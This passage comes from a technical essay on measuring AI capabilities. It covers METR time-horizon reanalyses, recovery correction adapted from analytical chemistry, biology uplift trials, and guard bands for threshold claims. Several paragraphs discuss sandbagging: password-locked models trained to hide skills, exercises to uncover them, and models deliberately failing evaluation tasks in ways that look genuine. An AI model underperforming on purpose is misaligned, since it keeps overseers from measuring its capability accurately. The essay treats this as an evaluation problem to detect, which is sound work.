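In both versions, f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat stretch, a task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 4. An AI whose ability falls there has a very uncertain horizon, for the same reason that a flat calibration curve gives a very uncertain capability. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 also takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's graph.

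The correction mainly changes the results for six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new estimates are outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the new curves almost coincide with the old one. But the old curve in this comparison has a shared slope, which had already lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about eight hours, so the close match does not support the 12-hour figure.

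Nguyen and Fithian tested their two models on families left out of the fit. Both models beat the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. This evidence comes from pooling all the AIs, since the data for most individual AIs could not distinguish the methods.

They also plotted the abilities without converting them to hours. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's graph is thus a good record of AI ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

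Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because METR ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Hard tasks lower the 80% horizon more than easy ones raise it. But METR fits its curve to the results on all the tasks, so the variation already makes the curve's slope shallower. Nguyen and Fithian's second model includes the variation explicitly and averages over it, and its curves for the strongest AIs are almost the same as those of the simpler model. A tenfold error in those AIs' 80% horizons therefore looks unlikely, if the 80% horizon means the length at which an AI solves 80% of tasks on average.

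### Ranking and doubling time

When the gaps between AIs' time horizons are large, their ranking is more certain than the horizons themselves. According to Lee, METR's estimates were 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Each horizon is 4 to 10 times the previous one, and none of the reanalyses moved an AI's horizon relative to the others by as much as a factor of 4. The ranking also seems to be more certain than the exact horizons on other tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR's curve and a simple exponential decay to results on mathematical programming puzzles, and found that the two agreed closely on the ranking and on the rough size of the horizons.

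Rankings of AIs with similar horizons are less reliable, and if each AI has its own slope, they can depend on the chosen success rate. In a hypothetical example, one AI has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.5, and another has a 50% horizon of 6 hours and a slope of 1. At 80%, the order reverses, with horizons of 30 minutes for the first and 90 minutes for the second. A shared slope rules out such reversals, whatever the shape of f.

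Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview may still be distinguishable even though their intervals overlap almost completely. METR resamples the tasks independently for each AI, but both took the same suite, so comparing them task by task would remove much of the shared uncertainty.

The doubling time is the most robust result. METR's original graph showed horizons doubling about every four months, and ErnestScribbler found that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. This is because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is too, so the line on a logarithmic graph moves up or down without changing its slope. The error affects only the date at which AIs reach a given horizon. At one doubling every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts that date by about five months. Even the tenfold error that Moss proposed would shift it by 13 months,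 which fits Moss's conclusion that it would change forecasts by no more than about a year.

An error in recorded task times that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short. The public data are not enough to test this. If the error grew steadily from nothing at one minute to a factor of two at 16 hours, the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter than the published one.

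Claims about recent acceleration are much less robust than the long-run trend. The horizon seemed to double in the two months between the releases of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about seven hours. If GPT-5.2's horizon stays near six hours on those tasks, the implied doubling time is nearly eight months. Lee was right to say in April that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

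### The November 2026 task suite

METR published new results from a longer suite on 20 November 2026. The full title of the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old one, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which AIs do worse.

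Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have horizons of about a working week on the tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the highest estimates are now two and a half times METR's old limit of 16 hours, and longer than any task in the old suite. The level also fits the earlier trend, because an increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in September, when OpenAI released Astra, is one doubling every four months.

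The range of horizons that METR can measure reliably may have grown by less than its highest estimate has. To measure a 40-hour horizon well, METR needs many tasks that take much longer than 40 hours and that the AI usually fails. Otherwise, Astra's estimate has the same problem as the earlier one for Opus 4.6, in that the lower bound is informative but the upper bound mostly reflects the shape of the curve.

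Human times are also harder to get for such tasks, because few people will spend several weeks on a test problem. METR therefore has to rely more on estimates, which were already noisier than timed attempts in the old suite. Random errors in the estimates would partly average out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate long projects would make the horizon appear to grow faster than it does.

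When METR (2026) moved to Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it retested 14 earlier models on the larger suite and found that the new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals. This was a useful check on the lower part of the scale, but it cannot validate the part above 30 hours, where there are no older measurements to compare. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human completion time on longer tasks. If the scale has another flat stretch beyond a day or a week, a small improvement in ability could carry an AI across it and appear on the graph as a leap.

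## Recovery: how much of the target capability the proxy reveals

The estimate of 40 for the new system assumes that its score reflects its capability as fully as the reference systems' scores reflected theirs. If the evaluators prompted the new system badly, its true capability could be 50. If some test answers leaked into its training data, it could be 30. Chemists face a similar problem when part of a substance stays stuck in the sample. They measure this as recovery, the amount found divided by the amount present.

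### Adding a known amount

To measure a pesticide in spinach, a chemist first has to extract it from the leaves into a clean solution, and some of it usually stays behind. Thompson, Ellison and colleagues (1999), in *Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement*, define recovery as the proportion of the substance that the procedure extracts and presents for measurement. The usual way to estimate it is to add a known amount, called a spike, to a second portion of the sample and analyse both portions:

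recovery = (result with the spike − result without it)/amount added.

If the plain portion gives 12 micrograms and the portion with 10 extra micrograms gives 20, the chemist has recovered 8 of the 10, so the recovery is 0.8. Dividing 12 by 0.8 gives a corrected result of 15 micrograms.

Calibration converts an instrument's reading into an amount. Thorburn Burns, Danzer and Townshend (2002), in *Use of the terms “recovery” and “apparent recovery” in analytical procedures*, point out that a method can lose half the substance during extraction and still give the right answer if the calibration standards go through the same extraction and lose the same fraction. The calibration line then already allows for the loss. They reserve "recovery" for the yield of the extraction, and use "apparent recovery" for the result read from a calibration curve divided by the true value.

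Apparent recovery is the version AI evaluators need. A calibration curve already corrects for any shortfall that the new system shares with the reference systems, so only differences between the new system and the reference systems matter. For an AI test, recovery therefore means the capability inferred from the proxy divided by the true target capability.

In principle, evaluators could spike an AI system too. Suppose they train a copy of the new system on the target skill until a slower, direct study shows that its capability has risen by 20 points. They then do a new proxy run on each version, and the inferred capability rises by 16 points, so the recovery is 0.8. The system's lasting quirks on this proxy affect both versions and cancel. That leaves attempt noise of about 1.5 points of capability in each run, or 2.2 points in the difference. If the direct study is exact, dividing by 20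 gives the recovery a standard error of about 0.1.

If the training had added only 7 points, the same noise would have given a standard error of 0.3. For this reason, Thompson and colleagues advise adding at least as much of a substance as the sample already contains. Here that would mean adding 40 points, which would take the system beyond the strongest reference system.

A spike can be easier to recover than the substance already in the sample. Pesticide that a chemist has just dropped onto a leaf may wash off, while older residue has bonded to the plant. The measured recovery is then too high, so the corrected result is still too low. Similarly, a skill that evaluators have just trained into a model, in a format similar to the test, may show up more readily than one the model picked up by itself.

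A spike also cannot reveal a loss of fixed size. If poor prompting always lowers a system's inferred capability by 10 points, adding 20 points of capability still raises the inferred capability by 20. The evaluators would calculate a recovery of 1 and leave an estimate of 40 uncorrected when the true capability is 50.

A successful check at one level is weak evidence that a method works at other levels. Suppose the inferred capability is 6 + 0.8 × the true capability. A reference system with a true capability of 30 would have an inferred capability of 30, for an apparent recovery of 100%. But the inferred capability would be 14 for a system at 10, and 54 for a system at 60. Thorburn Burns and colleagues therefore recommend validating a method at several levels.

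Researchers have run tests of this kind on AI models since about 2024. They trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password, then checked whether an evaluator without the password could bring out the skill they knew was there. A little further training on good examples usually did so. In later exercises, one team hid skills and another searched for them, and training again worked better than studying the models' answers. But training sometimes also improved models in which no skill had been hidden, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. A password lock may also be easier to undo than a shortfall that arises naturally, just as a spike may wash off more easily than old residue.

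### The dispute over correction

Chemists disagree about whether to divide a result by the recovery, and Thompson and colleagues give the arguments on both sides. The case for correction is that a measurement should estimate the true amount, and a result known to be too low does not. Laboratories whose methods lose different amounts also cannot compare uncorrected results. The correction adds its own error, but chemists can estimate that error and include it in the result's uncertainty.

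Opponents of correction reply that a recovery measured in one material may be wrong for another, and that a small apparent loss may be noise, in which case correcting for it makes the result worse. They also worry that corrected results, which have wider stated errors, could make a laboratory look unreliable in court. Thompson and colleagues answer that the uncorrected result looks more precise only because its stated error leaves out the bias.

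The guidelines recommend correction unless there is a specific reason against it. AOAC International, an association of analytical chemists that helped write them, accepted the scientific principles but not correction as a general policy. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, carries a version that omits the two sentences recommending correction but still requires laboratories to state whether they corrected a result, by how much, and how they worked out the amount.

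One accepted reason for not correcting a result for recovery, which applies directly to AI, is that the procedure itself may define the quantity. If a laboratory reports "extractable lead", meaning whatever a standard procedure extracts, recovery is 1 by definition. Similarly, a developer who claims only that a model scores 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, with a given prompt and set of tools, has nothing to correct. The score does need correcting if the developer uses it to claim that the model would or would not help a novice.

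The other reason is that an authority may have set a legal limit using uncorrected data, in which case correcting only the sample would make the comparison unfair. Similarly, OpenAI's cut-offs for its biology tests are scores that human experts achieved on the same questions, so evaluators should compare them with a model's uncorrected score. If they raised the model's score to allow for poor prompting, they would also have to ask how much the experts' scores understate the experts' abilities.

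If part of a substance is bonded too tightly for the procedure to extract, Thompson and colleagues say that no valid correction for the loss is possible and that the laboratory should report only the "available" amount. The equivalent for AI is to report the capability that a stated amount of effort brought out.

### What moves recovery away from 1

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, settings and sometimes further training. Weak elicitation lowers recovery. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, by changing two settings in its developer interface. One lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compresses a long history to fit in the model's memory. The model did not change, so an evaluator who used other settings would have underestimated its capability.

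Evaluators can look for such a shortfall by increasing their effort in stages. The paper *Measurement uncertainty* discusses a similar technique, extraction profiling, in which chemists use the course of an extraction to predict its recovery. Suppose four rounds of prompting, each better than the last, give estimates of 30, 36, 39 and 40.5. Each gain is half the previous one, so if that pattern continues, the estimates will approach 42. Recovery in the first round was therefore 30/42, or about 0.71. The calculation can't reveal abilities that no amount of prompting would bring out.

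A proxy that is easier than the target pushes recovery above 1. METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured this effect for software. METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects. These issues had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The maintainers' automatic tests served as the proxy. The target was a contribution that the project could accept without substantial extra work, which METR's staff judged by hand.

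The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs (95% interval ±19 percentage points). METR reviewed 15 contributions by hand and found none acceptable as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. With no successes in four, the 95% upper bound on the share of passing contributions that are acceptable is 53%, so even this tiny sample implies that the tests overstated the agent's success rate by a factor of at least 1.9.

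That factor depends on how one defines the target. METR estimated that the four passing contributions needed 26 minutes of further work on average, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a maintainer. The tests are therefore much less misleading if the target is how much work the agent saves. METR also cautions that these projects have unusually high standards and that its agent was basic. The model dates from early 2025, so the result is better evidence about this kind of scoring than about current agents.

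Leaked answers also raise recovery. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the maintainer's solution online. Excluding such runs is better than dividing by a recovery factor, because leaks don't inflate all systems' scores by the same proportion. Suppose 10% of the invented test's tasks have leaked and a system always solves those. A system with a true capability of 40 would then appear to have 47, a recovery of 1.18. At a capability of 70, the recovery would be only 1.06. A system with none of the capability would appear to have 11, which dividing by a recovery factor could not reduce to zero.

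### The corrected estimate and its error

If E is the estimate from the proxy and R the recovery, the corrected estimate is C = E/R. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, ln C = ln E − ln R. A small error in a quantity changes its logarithm by roughly the relative error, and the variances of independent errors add. With u for each standard error, this gives the formula in the guidelines:

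(u_C/C)² = (u_E/E)² + (u_R/R)².

The new system's estimate is 40 with a standard error of 5.3, which is a relative error of 13.3%. If the recovery is 0.8 ± 0.1, its relative error is 12.5%. The corrected estimate is then 40/0.8 = 50. Its relative error is √(0.133² + 0.125²) = 18.2%, which gives a standard error of 9.1 points.

There are several ways to get a 95% lower bound from this. The delta method treats the errors in C as a symmetrical bell curve and subtracts 1.645 standard errors. The log-scale method assumes that the logarithm of C follows a bell curve, so it multiplies 50 by e^(−1.645 × 0.182). Fieller's method keeps every C for which

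(40 − 0.8C)² ≤ 1.645² × (5.3² + C² × u_R²).

| Recovery | Corrected estimate | Lower bound, delta | Lower bound, log scale | Lower bound, Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 ± 0.1 | 50 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 36.7 |
| 0.8 ± 0.3 | 50 | 17.3 | 26.0 | 29.0 |

With a standard error of 0.1 in the recovery, all the bounds are above the threshold of 30. They are still 32 to 35 with the larger multiplier of 1.943, which allows for having only eight reference systems. The uncorrected estimate narrowly failed to support a claim that the system was above the threshold, so the known-addition test changed the conclusion.

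With a standard error of 0.3 in the recovery, the corrected estimate is still 50, but every bound is below 30. An evaluator who reported only the 50 would hide whether the claim is well supported. More runs of the new system would not help much, because the error in the recovery alone would give the corrected estimate a standard error of almost 19 points.

The methods differ more in the second case because dividing by an uncertain number produces lopsided errors. If the true recovery is 0.5, the capability is 80, while if it is 1.1, the capability is 36. Fieller's 95% bounds are 29 and 132, so the upper bound is much further from the estimate of 50. The delta method doesn't account for this asymmetry and puts the lower bound too low. To put the system above the threshold, the evaluators need to know the recovery to within about 0.27 by Fieller's method and 0.16 by the delta method. If the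 standard error of the recovery exceeded 0.49, Fieller's upper bound would be infinite.

Chemists disagree about whether to correct for recovery, and the choice affects the conclusion here. A common rule is to correct only if the recovery differs from 1 by more than about two standard errors. A recovery of 0.8 ± 0.1 is on that borderline. If the evaluators don't correct, Thompson and colleagues still require them to include the uncertainty in the recovery, because the experiment has not shown that it is exactly 1. The estimate then stays at 40, its standard error rises to 6.6, and the lower bound falls to 29. The same data therefore show that the system is above the threshold only if the evaluators apply the correction. Evaluators should decide whether to apply it before they see the score.

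If the proxy is too easy, the correction lowers the estimate. A recovery of 1.25 ± 0.1 would reduce it from 40 to 32, with a lower bound of 24. The formula also requires the errors in E and R to be independent. If the evaluators had used the original test run for both the estimate and the known-addition test, an unusually lucky run would have raised E and lowered R, and both errors would have raised C.

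### Detection and quantification limits after correction

The invented test's detection limit of 22 points is the smallest capability it reliably detects when recovery is 1. At a recovery of R, a system needs a true capability of 22/R points to score like a 22-point system with a recovery of 1.

| Recovery | Detection limit in true capability |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 18 |
| 1 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 44 |

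The test can reliably detect a system at the threshold of 30 only if recovery is at least 0.74. An estimated recovery of 0.8 ± 0.1 does not guarantee that, because its 95% lower bound is 0.64, which gives a detection limit of 35. Poor elicitation is therefore most dangerous for negative results. A developer could truthfully report that a test with a detection limit of 22 found nothing, even though the model could be above 30.

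Poor elicitation leaves the critical score at 19.3, because it does not lower the score of a system with none of the capability. But if 10% of the tasks have leaked, such a system scores 19 on average and exceeds the critical score nearly half the time.

Uncertainty in the recovery also limits precision, because it adds the same relative error at every level. With a recovery of 0.8 ± 0.1, the relative error cannot fall below 12.5%, so the test has no 10% quantification limit. Even with an exactly known calibration line, the 20% quantification limit rises from 25 to 40 points.

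These figures assume that recovery is the same at all levels, which is often false near zero. Thompson and colleagues describe surfaces that can hold a fixed amount of a substance, so that recovery is close to zero at very low concentrations but the loss is negligible at high ones. An AI agent with clumsy tools may similarly lose a fixed amount of capability, say 10 points. Recovery is then 0.8 for a system at 50 but only 0.67 for one at the threshold of 30. Dividing the second system's estimate of 20 by 0.8 would give 25, which is still too low. If evaluators can measure recovery at only one level, they should measure it at the threshold, as Thompson and colleagues suggest for regulatory limits.

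### Biology tests and laboratory work

Two trials published in February 2026 give an idea of how much of the target capability biology tests reveal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices written questions and coding problems. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a factor of 3.5. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 refers to the odds of a correct answer, which rise faster than the success rate. On one task, assembling DNA fragments on a computer, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. On a long-form virology test, people with models did no better than those without.

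Effects were much smaller in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, where few participants in either group completed the three core tasks. The largest improvement was in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. A later analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

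As a proxy for laboratory work, the written tests overstate the benefit by a factor of about 3.5/1.4 = 2.5, with a rough 95% interval of 1.2 to 5 from the combined uncertainties of the two trials. The factor's relative error is nearly 40%, about the same as for the recovery of 0.8 ± 0.3, which left the case of the invented system undecided. The true error is larger because the trials used different people, tasks and models. The laboratory result is also compatible with no benefit, in which case the written tests would have measured something unrelated to laboratory success.

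Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write most biology tests, in technical language, while novices often do not know what to ask and cannot recognise a wrong answer. The models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Participants with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but got the materials right about as often as those without access. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that text describes badly.

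In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters also made predictions well above the actual completion rates. They expected 12% of participants to complete the core tasks without models and 27% to complete them with models.

The trial may have a recovery below 1 for the most worrying cases. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to a model never uploaded a picture to it. A more skilled user might have got more help. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have closed the gap. Hong and colleagues turned off the models' safety classifiers, so refusals should have hindered participants less than they would an ordinary user.

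Completion rates also leave out partial progress. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and those who grew cells did so about six days sooner. An evaluator who defined the target as progress through a protocol would find a smaller gap between the written tests and the laboratory.

These results are for models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Models from late 2026 are much stronger, but no comparable laboratory trial has used them, so it is unknown whether written tests overstate their practical help by as much as they did for the earlier models.

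### Benchmarks and research inside AI companies

For AI research, companies can observe the target capability directly by recording how often agents succeed at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how successful coding agents were at tasks OpenAI researchers gave them.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
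| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the two October figures, each placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, crosses 50% success at about 2.2 hours. On METR's tasks with checkable answers, the best models reach 50% at about a working week, which is 18 times as long. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* finds a bigger gap at 80% success. Agents manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. As measures of autonomous research ability, the benchmarks would therefore have a recovery of about 20 to 40.

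Much of this 33-fold gap may come from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's researchers estimate how long a task would take them, a tenfold difference in speed would leave a factor of about three for messier work. The benchmark figure in Naam's comparison is also extrapolated from a general capability index rather than measured directly, and the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

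The remaining gap fits other evidence that agents do best where a program can check the answer, such as their weaker results on the judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 suite. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those for launching one, and 25% of those for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single recovery figure for "AI research" would hide these differences. Chemists call the equivalent problem matrix mismatch, which occurs when they measure recovery in one material and apply it to another.

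Success on delegated work is not a perfect reference value either, since researchers choose what to delegate. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that changes in these choices may explain part of the improvement since March. If researchers delegated only monitoring and the code for running models, and the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% with no change in the agents. If researchers instead gave better agents harder problems, the success rate could understate the improvement. A fixed sample of past tasks, which each new agent attempts from the same starting point, would separate changes in the agents from changes in what researchers delegate.

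### Using a recovery measured on older systems

Evaluators will usually have measured recovery on earlier models, because direct studies take months. Thompson and colleagues suggest testing at least ten varied examples of a material and using the standard deviation of the recoveries as the main part of the uncertainty. Suppose ten earlier models have recoveries that average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average has a standard error of only 0.03, but the next model's recovery could differ from the average as much as the other ten did. The uncertainty for the next model is therefore 0.1 × √(1 + 1/10), or about 0.105. Using 0.03 instead would raise the delta-method lower bound from about 35 to 39.

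Even the 0.105 figure holds only if the new system resembles the old ones. A new model might refuse more questions, have been trained on similar tasks, or need tools that did not exist when the evaluators designed the test. When a laboratory uses a method on materials outside the range it validated, Thompson and colleagues prefer a new recovery experiment to a guess at the extra uncertainty. Chemists also include a spiked sample or a reference material in routine runs, and investigate if its recovery moves outside the usual range. AI evaluators could repeat the known-addition test on each new model.

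*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a way to check proxies for harmful tasks without running those tasks. Researchers describe many tasks by a common set of features and calculate how similar any two are. They then test whether people's results on the proxy predict their results on other safe tasks within a set distance of it. The paper suggests an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as an example of a pass mark, where R² is the share of the variation in results that the proxy predicts. Researchers would extend the proxy to less similar, dangerous targets only after it passes.

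An R² of 0.25 is a low pass mark for a threshold claim, because the typical prediction error is still 87% of what it would be without the proxy. Among the invented reference systems, whose capabilities have a standard deviation of 24 points, predictions would be off by about 21 points, compared with about 5 for the invented test. Even a high R² would not establish how much of the capability the proxy reveals. If a proxy revealed exactly half of every system's capability, a fitted regression would still predict perfectly, because its slope would absorb the factor of two. The final step, from safe tasks to a dangerous one, would also remain untested. The proposal still improves on current practice, in which developers choose proxies mainly on expert judgement, because it would rule out proxies that cannot predict even similar safe tasks.

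Under the same framework, researchers would use a new model's scores on public benchmarks to forecast how much help it gives. They would fit a regression to past trials with human participants, and run new trials only for spot checks and for models whose forecast passes a set limit. This would be much faster than running a new trial for every model, but it relies on recovery staying the same from one generation of models to the next. Fitting a reliable regression on several benchmarks would also take many more trials than exist. The forecast would stop rising once models neared 100% on the benchmarks, even if the real help continued to grow.

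## Deciding whether a system exceeds a threshold

The claim that a system is above a threshold rests on four premises: the score is sound, the calibration curve applies to the new system, the recovery is known well enough, and the lower confidence bound exceeds the threshold. The claim that a system is below the threshold rests on the first three premises and an upper confidence bound under the threshold.

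### The verdicts in the invented test

A system at the threshold of 30 should score 34 on the invented test. With eight reference systems, it has a 5% chance of scoring more than

34 + 1.943 × 4 × √(1 + 1/8 + (30 − 35)²/4,200) = 42.3,

and the same chance of scoring less than 25.7. Without a correction for recovery, evaluators can therefore claim "above 30" when the estimated capability is at least 40.3, and "below 30" when it is at most 19.7. In tasks, that means at least 170 successes out of 400, or at most 102. The new system solved 168, so its case is undecided.

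These cut-offs are critical scores, so a system that sits right at one of them gets the verdict only about half the time. To reach "above 30" in 95% of evaluations, a system needs a true capability x for which

x = 40.3 + 9.7 × √(1.125 + (x − 35)²/4,200).

The solution is 50.9. The matching calculation for "below 30" gives 8.6.

| True capability | "Above 30" | "Below 30" | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
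| 0 | under 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | under 1% | 93% | 7% |
| 20 | under 1% | 48% | 52% |
| 30 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 40 | 48% | under 1% | 52% |
| 50 | 94% | under 1% | 6% |
| 60 | 99% | under 1% | 1% |

We often cannot tell whether a system with a value between about 9 and 51 exceeds the threshold. This interval covers more than half of the reference systems' range. Halving the scatter of scores around the line would narrow the interval to between 20 and 40.

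The table also shows why failing to prove one claim doesn't prove the other. A developer who took "not shown to be above 30" to mean "below 30" would clear a system with a true capability of 40 about half the time. A developer who took "not shown to be below 30" to mean "above 30" would wrongly classify a system with a true capability of 20 as above the threshold just as often.

### Arguing that a system is above the threshold

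A stronger system scores 50 on the invented test. Its estimated capability is 50 and its 95% lower bound is 39.7, so the evaluators claim that its capability is above 30.

Memorised answers or a lenient grader could have inflated the score, so the evaluators can work out how many spurious successes the claim allows. The system solved 200 tasks and needed 170, so the claim holds if no more than 30 of the successes are spurious. Reading through all 200 is tedious, but it would show whether the number is higher than that.

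The objection that the calibration curve doesn't apply is harder to answer. If the developer trained the system on tasks like those in the proxy, the system could score 50 with a capability of only 25, and data from the eight reference systems would not reveal this. The best check is a second proxy that the developer could not have trained for. The objection is weaker if it is only that the new system is stronger than the reference systems, because the claim depends on how high a system at 30 could plausibly score, and the reference systems at 20, 30 and 40 show that.

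Poor elicitation does not weaken the claim, because it would mean the true capability is even higher. The evaluators only have to show that, after calibration, the proxy overstates the new system's capability by no more than a factor of 39.7/30, or 1.32.

Critics can also attack the threshold. A precise bound can't settle whether a system gives "meaningful help to a novice", because that phrase doesn't specify a point on a scale. To limit such disputes, Gekker, Segal and colleagues suggest that a threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a result exceeds it. They would have the experts argue about the threshold while designing the evaluation, when disagreement does much less damage than during the final assessment. If the threshold's meaning is still in dispute after the test, the evaluators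 can at least report 39.7 as the lowest capability they would defend.

### Arguing that a system is below the threshold

If a system scores 22, the estimate is 15 and the upper bound is 25.4, so the evaluators claim that the system is below 30.

Failures on hard tasks are more difficult to interpret than successes, which usually have only one explanation. A model may fail because it refused, ran out of memory, was given a faulty task or deliberately underperformed. This system failed 312 tasks, and if just 15 of those should have been successes, the results would no longer support the claim that it is below the threshold. Evaluators can turn off the model's safeguards and read the failed attempts to check for such cases, but a model that underperforms on purpose may produce failures that look genuine.

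The calibration curve is also less reliable here because a strong model that refuses many tasks can score as low as a weak one. Evaluators can check whether the new system's failures resemble those of the weak reference systems, which made real attempts at the tasks but got them wrong.

Recovery is the weakest premise for most real claims of this kind. The claim about the system at 15 requires a recovery of at least 25.4/30, or 0.85. With a recovery of 0.8, the upper bound would be about 32, which is above the threshold of 30. Users may also find better prompts and tools after release, so even a correct claim can go out of date. Evaluators can address this only by limiting the claim to a stated amount of effort and repeating the test as methods improve.

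Showing that a capability is present takes different evidence from showing that it is absent. A careless evaluation can do the first, provided the successes are real, but not the second.

### Guard bands and equivalence tests

Manufacturers and regulators face the same decision when they check whether a product meets its specification. They can require the reading to fall inside the specified limit by some margin, which the international guide JCGM 106, *The Role of Measurement Uncertainty in Conformity Assessment* (2012), calls a guard band. Without one, an item exactly at the limit passes half the time. A common guard band is two standard uncertainties, which keeps the chance of wrongly accepting an item to about 2.3%.

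The guard band goes on the side of the limit that makes the more serious error less likely. The guide's example is a speeding ticket, where the police must be sure that the driver broke the limit. If their radar has a relative standard uncertainty of 2% and they want to be 99.9% sure that a car exceeded 100 km/h, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. An inspector of brake parts would put the guard band on the other side of the limit and reject some parts that might be within the specification.

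The invented test has a guard band of 10.3 points on each side of the threshold of 30. A developer who releases a system without extra safeguards whenever the estimate is below 30 uses no guard band. OpenAI's rule for automated scores comes close to this.

An equivalence test applies the same idea to differences. Researchers start by assuming that the difference is large and look for evidence against that. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption of no difference, so a small, noisy study tends to find nothing. For an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin in advance, test whether the difference is below the upper end and whether it is above the lower end, and claim equivalence only if both tests succeed at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring a 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin. Drug regulators typically require the interval for a generic medicine's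 absorption to lie between 80% and 125% of the original's.

For a dangerous capability, only the upper end of the interval around the estimated effect matters. In the pooled analysis of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, language models multiplied novices' success rate by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. An ordinary test shows no significant effect. An equivalence test with a threefold margin would show that the increase was less than threefold, but a test with a twofold margin would not show that it was less than twofold. Someone who chose the margin after seeing the interval could therefore get either result.

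Developers sometimes argue that a new model is safe because it is about as capable as the last one. The invented test is too noisy to show that two systems are within 10 points of each other. The difference between their estimates has a standard error of about 7.1 points, so the 90% interval extends 13.7 points on each side of the observed difference. Even if the two estimates are identical, the interval includes differences larger than 10 points.

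### Setting the margin from the costs

The 5% error rate is a convention, and evaluators can replace it with a rule based on costs. Let p be the probability that the system is above the threshold, M the cost of failing to act on a system that is above it, and F the cost of acting on one that is below it. Acting has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F/(F + M).

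If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when p exceeds 5%. For evaluators with no strong prior expectation, this roughly means acting unless the 95% upper bound is below the threshold. The table gives results for other ratios on the invented test.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act if the estimate exceeds | Share flagged at a capability of 10 | At 20 | At 30 |
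|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | under 1% | 6% | 50% |
| 4 | 25.2 | 2% | 19% | 80% |
| 19 | 19.7 | 7% | 52% | 95% |
| 99 | 13.3 | 29% | 87% | 99% |

The main argument for applying safeguards in undecided cases is that leaving out necessary safeguards is a much worse error than applying unnecessary ones. A developer can lift unnecessary safeguards in a few weeks, but can't recall a stolen model or undo an attack. Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer who waits for proof that they are needed may not have them ready when that proof arrives.

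A developer benefits from a noisy test if undecided systems count as below the threshold, because noise makes it harder to show that a system is above it. Counting undecided systems as above the threshold instead gives the developer a reason to pay for more reference systems and better proxies.

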